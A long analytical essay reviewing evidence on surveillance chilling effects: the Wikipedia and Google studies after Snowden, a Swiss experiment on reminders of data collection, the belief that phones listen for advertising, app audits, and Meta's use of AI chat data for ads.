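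The remaining group, articles on domestic security agencies, is the closest match in subject, but its result is less clear. After Penney removed two articles with extreme months, the other 23 lost about 19% in June. Penney calls this drop statistically insignificant in the text, but the paper's results table gives a p-value of 0.010, meaning that chance alone would produce a drop that large about once in a hundred times. The contrast with the sensitive articles becomes clear only after a correction for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. The security articles then show a statistically insignificant drop of 7%, while the sensitive articles show a significant drop of 25%.

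Penney also ran a separate regression for each group. A significant drop in one group and an insignificant drop in another do not show that the two drops differ, because the second estimate may be less precise. A single regression on both groups could have tested the difference directly.

### Other explanations for the drop

Many students, who use Wikipedia heavily, start their summer holidays in June. The equation has no term for the time of year, and the data include only one earlier June. Penney considers 32 months long enough to account for seasonal changes, but a summer lull could explain much of the 15% fall across English Wikipedia. A lull explains the extra fall for terrorism articles less well, unless students read more about terrorism than about bridges.

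News about terrorism is a more serious alternative explanation. Two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, less than eight weeks before the first Snowden stories. If the attack led people to read articles on bombs and jihad, it raised the view counts just before the break. The earlier trend would then look steeper, and a return to normal would look like readers avoiding the topic. Articles on airports and bridges would show no such pattern, so the comparison groups do little to rule out this explanation.

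The US government made a similar objection in court. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had sued the NSA over its surveillance of internet traffic, with Penney as an unpaid expert. The Justice Department asked a statistician to review the study. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Salzberg Declaration*, objected that the 48 articles individually do not show a rise in traffic followed by an immediate and lasting drop in June 2013. Salzberg also objected that Penney had not adjusted for world events, apart from removing the Hamas article, and that adding up the traffic to such different articles hid what had happened to each.

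Penney (2019), in *Second Penney Declaration*, replied that most studies of this kind use aggregate data. Salzberg had also plotted the articles on a scale running to 600,000 views, which made the lines for most of them too small to see. The reply is partly fair, because a modest effect can easily be lost in the noise of a single article's traffic. But total views depend most on the most popular articles, so they cannot show whether views fell for most articles. A better test would be to calculate each article's percentage change and count how many fell.

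Some readers may have gone elsewhere for the same information, such as to another encyclopedia or to the summaries that Google began showing beside its search results in 2012, although the summaries would not explain a drop specific to terrorism articles in June 2013. A move to Tor, a system that hides who is visiting a website, would not explain the drop either, since a Wikipedia page opened through Tor still counts as a view. Readers were also switching to phones, and Penney counted only non-mobile views of the 48 articles. The 15% figure for all of English Wikipedia covers every device, so subtracting it may not remove the whole effect of the switch. The comparison articles are a better guide here because their counts came from the same source as those for the sensitive articles.

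### Google searches

Marthews, a privacy campaigner, and Tucker, an economist at MIT, had already looked for a similar effect in Google searches. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) covered 282 search terms in eleven countries. According to Priceonomics, they took sensitive terms from a Homeland Security list, as Penney later did, and added about 50 relatively neutral ones. Nearly 6,000 people rated how sensitive the terms were, according to Vice. A later version extended the data to 41 countries and 523,340 observations.

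The neutral terms serve the same purpose as Penney's comparison articles. Vice reports that less sensitive searches appeared to rise while the most suspicious fell, which a general decline in searching would not explain. Tucker's summary, published in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, gives a fall of around 5% in US searches for terms that might interest the government. Penney cites 4% from the version published as a book chapter in 2017. Another draft gives roughly 10% for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government, so the size of the fall depends on the version and on which terms count as sensitive.

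Google publishes an index of relative popularity, not the number of searches, so nobody can convert these percentages into a count of searches that people gave up. Tucker also acknowledges that the data cannot show what people did instead, such as switching to another search engine. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, attributed a rise in its daily queries to the PRISM news. It published no user counts, so the rise does not show how many people switched, and total queries cannot show whether people took their sensitive searches there.

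In *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, the statistician Thomas Lumley (2014) found the 2014 result interesting but warned against reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. Lumley called the change small but definite, and reasoned that at least some of those holding back were ordinary people, since there were presumably not enough terrorists in the United States to account for it. But searches that were sensitive for personal reasons had fallen too. Lumley wrote that either people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn or the drop had another cause.

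According to Tucker's summary, much of that second fall occurred outside the United States, in ten of its trading partners. Priceonomics also reports that users abroad cut back on personally sensitive terms such as "escorts", while Americans did not. Foreigners might reasonably have felt more exposed to an American agency, but that explanation was offered only after the result was known. In the United States, searches fell mainly for terms of interest to a government, which fits fear of the state better than it fits a general loss of interest.

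The Google study covers more countries and compares sensitive terms with neutral ones, while the Wikipedia study has actual counts over a longer period. Both relied on Homeland Security's view of what is suspicious and compared traffic before and after the same date, so they share some weaknesses, including that the Boston bombing happened close to that date. Together they make it fairly likely that sensitive reading and searching fell by several per cent, but they do not support the claim that surveillance scared away a third of the readers.

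### Did the effect last?

Penney describes the Wikipedia effect as long-term and possibly permanent, because views of the 47 articles were still declining in August 2014. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about public interest in privacy. It compared Bing searches, visits to privacy-related pages and use of privacy tools, mainly in the United States, between the three weeks before 6 June 2013 and the 30 weeks after it.

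The reactions were small and mostly brief, although the press kept writing about surveillance. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23% but were back at or below their old level by the second week. Views of the article on surveillance rose by 75% and returned to normal by the fifth week. The number of American Tor users rose by up to 10%, but only in the third to fifth weeks. The share of Bing users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week, whereas the share searching for the "royal baby" rose by 1.5 points on the day Prince George was born.

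These findings are compatible with Penney's because they concern different behaviour. Someone can lose interest in privacy policies within two weeks and still hesitate before opening an article on dirty bombs. Avoiding a topic takes no effort, unlike installing Tor, which takes time and some technical confidence. Still, Preibusch's results make it less plausible that fear was growing, since people who were becoming more afraid would presumably keep some interest in protecting themselves.

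The declining slope is also weaker evidence of a lasting effect than it appears. If the fitted line continued, views of the 47 articles would implausibly reach zero a little over seven years after the disclosures. One news event would more likely cause a sharp drop and then a recovery, as Büchi and colleagues suppose, although new disclosures kept appearing for months. The topics may instead have gone out of date. The Homeland Security list included the Tamil Tigers and the Basque group ETA but not Islamic State, which dominated the news by the summer of 2014. Readers could have moved on to newer groups without being afraid. The sudden drop is therefore better evidence of a chilling effect than the slow decline.

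### A belief that was true

Snowden's documents revealed the government's surveillance but did not limit it. If the drop in traffic was a chilling effect, accurate information made people less willing to read lawful material. As with letters about data breaches, that doesn't make the disclosures a mistake, because people can argue for changing a programme only once they know about it.

The belief that spread in June 2013 was broadly true. The NSA was collecting internet communications on a large scale, even if no analyst ever looked at a particular reader's visit to Wikipedia. The traffic data therefore support the idea that a change in belief can change behaviour while the surveillance stays the same, but they don't show that a false belief would have the same effect.

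## A six-week Swiss experiment on reminders of data collection

Unlike in the Snowden studies, researchers running an experiment can choose at random who hears about surveillance, so other events that week affect both groups equally.

The psychologists White and Zimbardo published an early experiment of this kind in 1975. They threatened to videotape some participants' opinions on marijuana and send the tapes to the FBI. Separately, they varied whether any taping took place, so they could distinguish the effect of the threat from that of the camera. Hacking with Care's *The “chilling effects” of surveillance on freedom of speech* (2014) reproduces the experiment's abstract.

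The experiment tested two theories that make opposite predictions. The first concerns deindividuation, or giving up one's individuality. As Festic and colleagues summarise it, people like to stand out in friendly company but want to be anonymous when they feel threatened. Surveillance singles them out, so they try to blend in by censoring themselves. The second theory concerns reactance, the urge to win back a threatened freedom. It predicts that people under surveillance will speak up more and turn against whoever is watching.

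In *Why protest?*, a master's dissertation on protest against internet surveillance, Nau (2014) reports that 44% of the threatened participants took the controversial view on legalising marijuana, compared with 77% of the others. The threatened participants also showed more fear and tended to say "you", "they" or "people", which distanced them from their own opinions. These results support the deindividuation theory. There may also have been some reactance, since commentators on the abstract at Hacking with Care quote a conclusion that the silence came with "increased disrespect for the government".

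A gap of 33 percentage points is large, but the threat was also large, involving a named police agency, a recording and an illegal drug. Most people who hold back online have only read or noticed something general about data collection.

### Nineteen articles in six weeks

Festic and colleagues tested this milder kind of prompt. They recruited German-speaking Swiss internet users aged 16 and over through the polling firm YouGov and sent each 19 prompts over six weeks in September and October 2023. To hide the purpose, they described the project as a study of online news. Of the 1,026 people originally sampled, they analysed data from the 827 who completed at least 12 prompts.

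Each prompt was a notification followed by a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. At each prompt, there was a 70% chance that both the notification and the article mentioned data collection and a 30% chance that neither did, so people saw a mixture of the two versions and served as their own controls. Festic and colleagues chose 70% so that most people would see many reminders, because they could not set up a separate group that saw none. In a pretest with 2,974 people, the articles had made readers feel more watched, but the notifications alone had not.

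Participants then answered questions about three activities. The table shows what they did and how the answers changed when the article mentioned data collection. The last column gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Activity | What participants did | Effect of a reminder | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion | Rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel sharing their opinion on the topic online | 0.17 points lower | 0.13 to 0.21 lower |
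| Searching | Said whether they felt comfortable searching for the topic and, if so, pasted in a result with its link | Odds ratio 0.87 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Revealing personal information | Answered a question such as whether they had had a COVID vaccination, or said they did not feel comfortable answering online | Odds ratio 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.93 |

A drop of 0.17 points is equivalent to about one answer in six moving down one step. It is about half the gap between men and women in the same study, as women rated their comfort 0.36 points lower.

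The opinion question is hypothetical, because nobody had to post anything. The other two come closer to measuring behaviour, because people who said they were comfortable searching had to find something and paste it in, and people who said they were comfortable with the personal question had to answer it. Saying "not comfortable" was the quickest way through the search task, and some participants later mentioned fatigue. But tiredness should affect both versions of an article about equally, so it would be more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one.

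### What an odds ratio of 0.87 means

An odds ratio of 0.87 does not mean that 13% fewer people were willing to search. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

If 70% of people would feel comfortable searching after an ordinary article, the odds of feeling comfortable are 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33. A reminder multiplies these odds by 0.87, which gives 2.03. Dividing the new odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability: 2.03 / 3.03, or about 67%. The reminder therefore lowers the share of people who feel comfortable by about three percentage points.

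The loss depends on the starting level, which is an assumption in each row below.

| Comfortable without a reminder | Searching, with a reminder | Revealing personal information, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.5% | 43.5% |
| 70% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 94.3% | 93.6% |

If nearly everyone is comfortable to begin with, the same odds ratio means a loss of about one person in a hundred. These conversions apply to a person who starts at the given level. The average loss would be a little smaller in a population whose members start at very different levels.

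Festic and colleagues describe the effects as small, as the theory of Büchi and colleagues predicts for any one reminder. In that theory, the concern is that small losses add up, because people encounter such reminders constantly and a little of each loss remains.

### Comparing people with themselves and with others

Suppose a participant rates her comfort at 4.0 on average after ordinary articles and at 3.8 after articles about data collection. The difference of 0.2 is a within-person effect. Her age, temperament and general distrust of technology cannot explain it, because they are the same on both kinds of day. All the results above are within-person effects. Because the version each participant saw was chosen at random, these results are good evidence that the articles caused the change.

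A between-person effect is a difference between people who saw many reminders and people who saw few. If reminders have a lasting effect, people who happened to get 16 should end up less comfortable on average than people who got 10. Festic and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind for sharing opinions or revealing personal information. They did find one for searching (p = 0.031), but one such result in three tests is weak evidence, and they describe the overall pattern as not robust. They conclude that people react to the immediate situation, and that these reactions need not become stable differences between people.

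The experiment was poorly suited to finding stable differences between people. With a 70% chance of a reminder at each of 19 prompts, nearly everyone who completed the study would have seen between 9 and 17. For sharing opinions, a person who saw only reminders was estimated to score 0.42 points lower than a person who saw none. That gap is larger than the within-person effect, but the true value could be anything from a loss of about 0.9 to a gain of 0.1. If each reminder lowered the score by 0.17 points on the day and had no later effect, the expected gap would be 0.17, which the study had little chance of detecting. Its failure to find between-person effects is therefore only weak evidence that the effects of reminders don't accumulate.

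Changes over the six weeks are also inconclusive. *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance*, a conference abstract on the experiment, reported from preliminary results that people felt more watched as time went on, and interpreted this as consistent with chilling effects building up. The final analysis also found that people felt more watched, but they became more comfortable sharing opinions, by about 0.23 points from the first prompt to the last. Comfort with revealing personal information fell, and comfort with searching did not change significantly. People may have got used to the study. Rating statements such as "My every move is watched online" at every prompt could also have made them think about surveillance, whichever articles they saw. Separating these influences from the effect of the reminders would require a group that saw no reminders for six weeks.

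A participant's reaction to one article may also have lasted until the next. If she still felt uneasy on Wednesday about what she had read on Monday, that unease would lower her comfort after Wednesday's ordinary article, and the experiment would underestimate the effect of reminders.

### Did the articles make people feel watched?

A manipulation check tests whether an experimental treatment changed what it was meant to change. The reminders were meant to increase perceived surveillance, which Festic and colleagues measured by averaging agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The reminders raised the average by 0.04 points, a very small increase that is statistically significant because the study collected more than 14,000 answers.

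The small rise in perceived surveillance is also hard to reconcile with the main result. Comfort with sharing opinions fell by 0.17 points on a scale of the same length, about four times as much as perceived surveillance rose. If feeling watched was the whole cause, a small increase in that feeling had a surprisingly large effect.

One possible explanation is that the four statements measure the wrong thing. They cover online life in general, and lasting differences between people accounted for about 82% of the variation in the answers. Someone who already thinks companies track everything will give the same answer before and after reading an article about tracking, even if the article makes the thought more vivid. If so, the check missed most of a real change.

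The other possibility is that the articles reduced comfort for reasons that had little to do with feeling watched. For one prompt, the ordinary article reported a new abortion ban in some US states. The version with a reminder described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared that someone could use the data against them in connection with the ban. That version mentions data collection, but it also shows frightened people and gives an example of self-protection that readers might copy. It also changes the subject, and a person may be happy to give an opinion on abortion law but have little to say about period-tracking apps.

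Randomisation shows that the articles caused the drop, but not which part of them did. A third group could have read an equally alarming article that didn't mention data collection, such as one about women travelling to another state for fear of prosecution. If comfort fell only after the article about apps, the mention of data collection would be the likely cause.

Festic and colleagues also left two topics, the online grooming of children and household electricity use, out of the main analysis because the manipulation check showed that the articles with reminders had not made readers feel more watched than the ordinary versions had. It seems reasonable to exclude reminders that had no effect, since they cannot test the theory, but chance could easily have made two of the 19 topics fail the check. Each topic had only about 540 readers for one version and 230 for the other, which gives a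 margin of error of roughly 0.13 points, and the true difference may be as small as 0.04. Publishing the results for all 19 topics alongside the main ones would show whether the exclusion mattered.

### What the focus groups add

Festic and colleagues anticipated some of these doubts. They shortened or lightly rewrote real news stories for the articles, and added the theme of data collection for the reminders. This makes the comparison less controlled but closer to what people read in ordinary life. Then, in April and May 2024, they invited 33 participants to five two-hour focus groups to find out how people had understood the study and whether they had behaved naturally.

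Nobody in the groups had worked out the experiment's purpose. Most had not noticed any difference between the two kinds of article, and those who had did not think it was systematic. This is evidence that participants were not guessing what the researchers hoped to find and supplying it, which is a common problem in experiments. It doesn't identify which part of the articles mattered, since people who did not notice a difference cannot say how it affected them.

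The participants also saw their own results, and most recognised themselves in them. Those who did not said they had held back less in the study than they do in daily life, because they trusted the university and had agreed to take part. Festic and colleagues infer that the experiment probably underestimates chilling effects. They add that every participant already lived with constant data collection, so the experiment measured only the effect of one more reminder.

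Both arguments are plausible, and a third supports the same conclusion. People who dislike being tracked may have been among the roughly 200 participants left out of the analysis because they completed too few prompts. But the focus groups took place about six months after the experiment, when participants knew its purpose, and a data collection expert from the research team presented the findings. In that setting, people may find it easy to agree that they censor themselves.

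The claim that everybody was affected needs similar caution. Festic and colleagues had planned to compare people who showed a chilling effect with people who did not, but judged from individual results that nobody was unaffected. In their own statistical model, however, the average effect on opinion sharing is −0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the effects follow a bell curve, as such models assume, about one person in six felt as comfortable as before or more so. Festic and colleagues report rare cases of this "warming effect" and suggest reactance as the reason, the theory White and Zimbardo had tested.

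The researchers found no consistent sign that the reminders affected women, older people or the less educated more than others. Women, older people and people without a university-level education were less comfortable sharing opinions and searching in the first place. However, the models meant to test whether reminders affected these groups differently produced no usable result for searching or for revealing personal information.

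### Do needs and social norms protect people?

People who badly need an answer might search for it regardless of news about data collection. Daoust-Braun and colleagues tested this idea in their survey of people who had taken part in the experiment. They give the example of Anna, who often feels a need to look up political information, and Max, whose friends expect him to comment on their posts. If such motives protect people from being deterred, Anna and Max should hold back less than others when they notice data collection.

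Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they felt a need to search, express opinions and reveal personal information online, and how much others expected them to do these things. They also rated how often the possibility of surveillance made them hold back. About 87% felt a strong need to search, but fewer than 8% felt a strong need, or strong social pressure, to share opinions or personal information.

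People with a stronger need to search reported holding back less, by 0.19 points for each extra point of need. But that alone does not mean that need protects people from the effect of noticing data collection. If it did, the link between noticing and holding back would be weaker among people with a strong need.

Daoust-Braun and colleagues tested for this flattening with both motives, need and social expectation, in each of the three activities. They then repeated the six tests, replacing noticing data collection with expecting bad consequences. They found no significant flattening in any of the twelve tests, and conclude that chilling effects may not depend on how strongly people are generally motivated to be online.

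This result does not rule out that need protects people from holding back. For searching, each extra point on the scale for noticing data collection was associated with 0.155 points more holding back. The best estimate is that an extra point of need reduces this figure by 0.03, but the data are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.12, which would remove most of the link. Nearly everyone felt a strong need to search, so there were few people without one for comparison. Each motive was also measured with a single question, which is imprecise. Daoust-Braun and colleagues acknowledge these problems, but they still found no consistent protection when they repeated the analysis with the answers grouped in other ways.

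They also suggest that a need felt at a particular moment may matter more than a general one. People who usually like to look things up might still avoid a sensitive search, and sudden chest pain might lead someone to search without thinking about who keeps the record. The survey asked only about general needs, so it cannot show whether people with an urgent need search despite their fear.

### From news articles to AI assistants

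Neither study tested AI assistants. The participants read about data collection in news articles, and no system talked to them or remembered what they had said. Other experiments have used cookie notices or lessons about privacy, which also differ from conversations with an assistant.

An assistant could have a stronger effect because mentioning a user's blood-pressure tablets gives her direct evidence of what it has stored about her, whereas an article about period-tracking apps describes a risk to other people, mostly in another country. The effect could also be weaker, because the mention may come with a benefit, such as a better recipe, and she may have switched the memory on herself.

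The Swiss design could be used to test directly how reminders of stored information affect an AI assistant's users. A provider could store the same kinds of facts about every consenting user and decide at random, in each conversation, whether the assistant mentions one of them. Researchers could then count how often users go on to ask about something sensitive. Because the stored information would be the same either way, a difference would show the effect of the reminder. The replies would have to be equally helpful in both versions, or the experiment would have the same weakness as the articles about abortion.

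## The belief that phones listen to conversations

Many people, like Zhang, have talked about something and then seen an advertisement for it, and many conclude that their phone was listening. If they are wrong, this is the closest real case to the dummy camera, since millions of people believe their phone's microphone is recording them when it isn't.

Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues (2025), in *My phone must be listening!*, surveyed 886 smartphone users in the United States, the Netherlands and Poland in spring 2023. Of the 300 Americans, 233 said they had received an advertisement that seemed related to an offline conversation. Other polls also find the belief widespread, including a 2019 telephone survey by Consumer Reports and a British poll from 2021, YouGov's *Three in five smartphone owners say it's likely that their device is actively listening to them without being prompted*. The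 figures vary with the question:

| Survey | What people believed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports, United States | Their phone records conversations without permission | 43% of smartphone owners |
| YouGov, Britain | Their phone probably listens without being prompted | 61% of smartphone owners |
| YouGov, Britain | They see advertisements for things they have talked about because a device is eavesdropping | 22% |
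| Segijn and colleagues, United States | Listening is at least a somewhat likely cause of such advertisements | 72% |
| Segijn and colleagues, Netherlands | The same | 55.8% |
| Segijn and colleagues, Poland | The same | 57.1% |

The two British figures suggest that many people think their phone may be listening without blaming it for the advertisements they see. The people Segijn and colleagues surveyed could also accept several explanations at once, and in all three countries they rated their own earlier online activity as a more likely cause than listening. Many of them therefore suspect that their phones listen but are not convinced of it.

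The suspicion was stronger among people who more often noticed advertisements that matched their conversations, who saw them sooner after the conversation, or who were more inclined to believe in conspiracies generally. People who rated themselves as good with technology were no less suspicious. The survey can't show whether the suspicion or the noticing came first, because someone who already suspects the phone will notice more matches.

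There is much less evidence on what believers do differently. Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* describes people putting masking tape over microphones. Segijn and colleagues suggest that believers may speak less freely near their devices, but they did not measure this. The belief is clearly common, but we can't tell from these surveys how many conversations it has stopped.

### What 9,100 apps sent

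Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Panoptispy*, looked for apps that secretly send out recordings. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected 17,260 Android apps and checked which ones asked for access to the microphone or camera, and which contained code for recording.
2. They ran 9,100 of the likelier suspects on ten real phones. A program tapped and swiped at random in each app, for 16 minutes at most.
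3. They routed the phones' internet traffic through software that could decrypt most of it, and searched it for audio, image and video files.

About 44% of all the apps asked for microphone access, but none of the 9,100 sent out any audio. Pan and colleagues did find 21 cases of apps sending images or video, and classed 12 as leaks. Android required no permission for an app to record its own screen. The delivery app GoPuff did this from the moment a user opened it and sent the video, which could include the user's postcode, to an analytics company.

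Pan and colleagues tested the method on an app they built to upload many kinds of media files, and recovered everything except raw, uncompressed audio. They also inspected unusually large transmissions by hand, in case an app had disguised a recording, and found no more media.

The study's biggest gap is that it could miss speech that an app turns into text before sending. Two voice assistants in the study did this, and a search for audio files could not detect it. Inspection by hand could miss it too, because the researchers checked only transmissions of at least 100 kilobytes, and an hour of continuous talk is roughly 9,000 words, or about 50 kilobytes of text.

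Pan and colleagues also did not examine what apps do in the background, and they tested no iPhones. The random tapping could not log in to accounts, so it probably would not have got past the opening screens of Facebook or Instagram, which people often suspect. They do not describe anyone talking near the phones, so software that waited for a particular word might have sent nothing. The study is good evidence that Android apps were not routinely uploading recordings in 2018, but weaker evidence that no large company was secretly listening for a few keywords.

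Later work has made the gap over text more important. *DiDOTS* (2024), a paper on hiding signs of dementia in transcribed speech, found that about a fifth of 10,070 apps asked for permission to record audio. Of the 1,743 whose code the researchers could analyse, 79% used speech-to-text software. The researchers checked the public descriptions of some of these apps, and 84% did not mention the software. The findings show that apps could transcribe conversations, but not that they do, since much of this software presumably serves ordinary features such as voice search.

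*Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022), an audit of Amazon's smart speakers, found that interests inferred from spoken requests to the device affected the advertisements users later saw on the web. The researchers gave speakers different invented users and compared the advertisements shown to each. However, none of the three studies found a company using overheard conversation, rather than requests addressed to a device, to target advertisements.

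### How an advertisement can match a conversation

Suppose a man looks up tents and then talks about camping with a friend at dinner. The next morning the friend, who has never searched for a tent, sees an advertisement for one on Instagram. The man's search prompted the conversation, and it may also have prompted the advertisement, because Instagram chooses advertisements partly by what a user's friends are interested in. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave this explanation in October 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Instagram CEO Adam Mosseri denies using phone microphones to eavesdrop on users*.

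Companies also have plenty of other data. The British consumer group Which? explains that Instagram's owner, Meta, can track people across hundreds of apps and websites unrelated to Instagram, and does so by default. Sometimes the advertisement comes before the conversation. Someone scrolls past an advertisement without noticing it, mentions the product a day later, then sees the advertisement again and thinks the conversation came first.

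Chance accounts for more matches than most people would expect. Suppose a person sees 100 advertisements a day, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of matching something they said that day:

Expected matches in a year = 100 × 365 × 1/10,000 = 3.65

The chance of at least one match in the year is then about 97%. If targeting made each match ten times more likely, the person would see about three matches a month. These numbers are invented, but they show that a few uncanny advertisements a year need no special explanation. People remember those few and forget the 36,000 or so that matched nothing. A recent conversation also makes a matching advertisement stand out, an effect psychologists call priming.

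If this account is right, the believers are wrong about the microphone but right that companies are profiling them. The case is therefore harder to separate from real surveillance than the dummy camera is. Someone who lowers their voice near a phone is reacting to an imaginary recording, but the advertisement that alarmed them came from real data collection.

### Real recordings and an invented service

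The belief also persists because devices have recorded people by mistake. In July 2019 a contractor who checked recordings from Siri, Apple's voice assistant, told the *Guardian* that Siri often switched on by accident and captured private conversations. The sound of a zip could trigger it. *Scientific American* reports that Apple had never explicitly told users that people might listen to their requests. Apple halted the reviews within a week, and later apologised and promised to ask for consent first. In 2018, Amazon's Alexa recorded a couple talking about hardwood floors and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees.

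Siri users sued Apple, and some said they had discussed Air Jordan trainers or the restaurant chain Olive Garden and then seen advertisements for them. Apple denied the allegations but agreed to pay $95 million. In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), approved the settlement for people whose private communications Apple had obtained, or third parties had received, after an unintended activation. People got around $8 per device, according to iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Siri recordings had ever influenced an advertisement, though someone who sees only the headline could easily think a court had.

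Advertisers have used microphones too. Pan and colleagues cite earlier research that found 234 Android apps constantly listening for ultrasonic signals, which people cannot hear, to track users. One company had developed the technique to learn what people were watching on television. A user who said one of these apps was secretly using the microphone for tracking would have been right, although the apps were not listening for speech.

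In 2023 the American company Cox Media Group began selling small businesses a service called Active Listening, which supposedly picked out likely customers from conversations near their phones and televisions. "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely," its website read. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged in its August 2026 complaint, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, that the service used no voice data and that Cox was reselling lists of email addresses at a large markup.

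Cox and two partner firms must pay $930,000, which the FTC will use to compensate Cox's business customers. None of it will go to people who heard about the service and became afraid to talk near their phones. The agency treated the invented surveillance as a fraud on the businesses that bought it. It added that a service that really listened would also have broken the law, because accepting an app's mandatory terms is not consent to being recorded at home. PPC Land reports that the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and that the final orders count transcripts as voice data.

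### Instagram's denial and Meta's announcement

Since at least 2016, Meta has denied that it listens through phone microphones. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, repeated the denial in a 2019 television interview and added, "I recognize you're not gonna really believe me" (CBS News, *Instagram's head insists the app isn't listening in on your conversations*).

Adam Mosseri tried again to dispel the belief in a video on 1 October 2025. The same day, Meta announced that it would start using people's conversations with its AI chatbot to choose the advertisements and posts they see. *Adam Mosseri's 'we're totally not spying on you' video is raising a lot of questions* noted the timing, and Roytburg (2025), in *Fortune*, also dates the announcement to that day. The change took effect on 16 December. These reports do not show whether Meta planned the overlap.

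Meta (2025) explained that under the new policy, someone who chats with its AI about hiking might see advertisements for hiking boots. The policy covers spoken as well as typed chats. In the same announcement, Meta promised to use the microphone only with permission and while the user is actively using a feature that needs it. This promise is consistent with the policy, since a person who talks to the chatbot has chosen to turn the microphone on. But under the policy, things users said aloud to their phones could affect the advertisements they saw.

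Meta does not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and several other sensitive topics to show people advertisements. It did not explain in the announcement whether, for instance, a request for low-salt recipes counts as health or as cooking. MacRumors (2025) reported that users can opt out only by not using the chatbot.

The policy may also produce more advertisements that seem to come from eavesdropping. Naidu (2025) found in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that the revised terms also cover what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. If a woman asks the chatbot for present ideas for her brother, who has just taken up climbing, the terms seem to let Meta show him advertisements for climbing shoes. He has typed nothing about climbing and remembers only telling his sister, so he might suspect that his phone was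 listening.

Christy Harris, a privacy manager at Meta, told reporters that people already assumed the company used AI chats in this way, according to Android Headlines. If so, they were wrong until Meta adopted the practice. Harris said this while promising openness, and Meta did notify users weeks ahead. There is still a risk that a company could treat a widespread fear as proof that people expect a practice and will put up with it.

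### Why a true denial may not work

A denial is weak evidence because a company that was listening would deny it too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the phone is listening ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that her phone listens to her, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If Meta would deny it whether or not it were true, a denial should leave her estimate at 60%. Then she sees an advertisement for something she mentioned at lunch. If she thinks the advertisement is five times as likely if her phone listens than if it doesn't, her odds rise to 7.5 to 1, or about 88%. If she then learns that her lunch companion had searched for the product, the advertisement is weaker evidence of listening, and her odds should fall back towards 1.5 to 1.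 An explanation of that advertisement can therefore change her mind even when a general denial can't. Some of the people Segijn and colleagues surveyed reasoned this way, suspecting the phone because they had never searched for the product and could think of no other cause.

Mosseri argued that constant listening would drain the battery and turn on the phone's microphone light, which is better than a bare denial. Continuous recording probably would drain the battery, but listening for a few keywords need not drain it, since phones already listen all day for phrases such as "Hey Siri". The argument about the light is more convincing because the phone's operating system controls the light and Instagram does not, but it cannot reassure someone who distrusts the phone's maker.

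Meta's advertisements help cause the belief, and after years of denying it, the company plainly knows the belief exists. Meta owes users at least a true statement about the microphone, but that statement doesn't explain why they saw a given advertisement. The company could reasonably be expected to tell them which website visit, purchase or friend's interest led to it, as far as it can without exposing the friend. This explanation might make some people feel more watched, as with the accurate profiles in Zhang's study. Only collecting or using less data would help someone who minds being predictable.

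People suspect listening more when an advertisement soon follows a conversation, so Meta could also easily reduce the belief by waiting a week before showing the advertisement. Fewer users would feel overheard, but the company would hold the same information about them.

### Evidence that could persuade a sceptic

A user who suspects that an app is listening can start by revoking its microphone permission. If the uncanny advertisements continue at the same rate, that app's access to the microphone is unlikely to be the cause, although another app could still be recording conversations and sharing the data.

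A better test would also deal with coincidence and selective memory. The user lists 20 products they have no interest in, has someone pick ten at random, and talks about only those near the phone, without searching for any of them. A friend who does not know which ten were picked then counts the advertisements for all 20. If five of the products are advertised, the probability that all five would be ones the user talked about by luck is about 1.6%. If the five are split roughly evenly between the two groups, there is no sign of listening.

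One person's test could miss a rare practice, so independent researchers would need to repeat it on many phones, including iPhones, with accounts logged in and over weeks instead of minutes. They should also check that the test can detect targeting when it does happen. Since December 2025, they have been able to do this conveniently by chatting with Meta's AI about ten other harmless products, which should make ads for those products more common. If those ads increased but ads for the products mentioned aloud did not, a sceptic would have a much better reason than Meta's word to believe its denial.

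## Human and machine watchers compared in experiments

A person who suspects their phone is listening may imagine an employee with headphones or a program searching for keywords. Experiments comparing human watchers with software have produced conflicting results about which people mind more. Software can also make people feel that someone is present when nobody is, which complicates the comparison.

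For a marketing campaign, Microsoft once ran a search engine with a virtual librarian called Ms. Dewey. An actress on video reacted to people's searches and tapped on the screen if they kept her waiting. Microsoft presumably logged the searches, like any search engine. Calo argues in *People Can Be So Fake* (2010) that Ms. Dewey raised a privacy problem separate from that logging, because a human-like voice, face or way of talking makes people feel observed and evaluated even when they know it is a machine. Encryption and anonymity can't remove that feeling, since it doesn't depend on what a company collects. Calo expected searching to become more like a conversation, and feared that people would then hesitate to look up embarrassing symptoms or explore fringe ideas.

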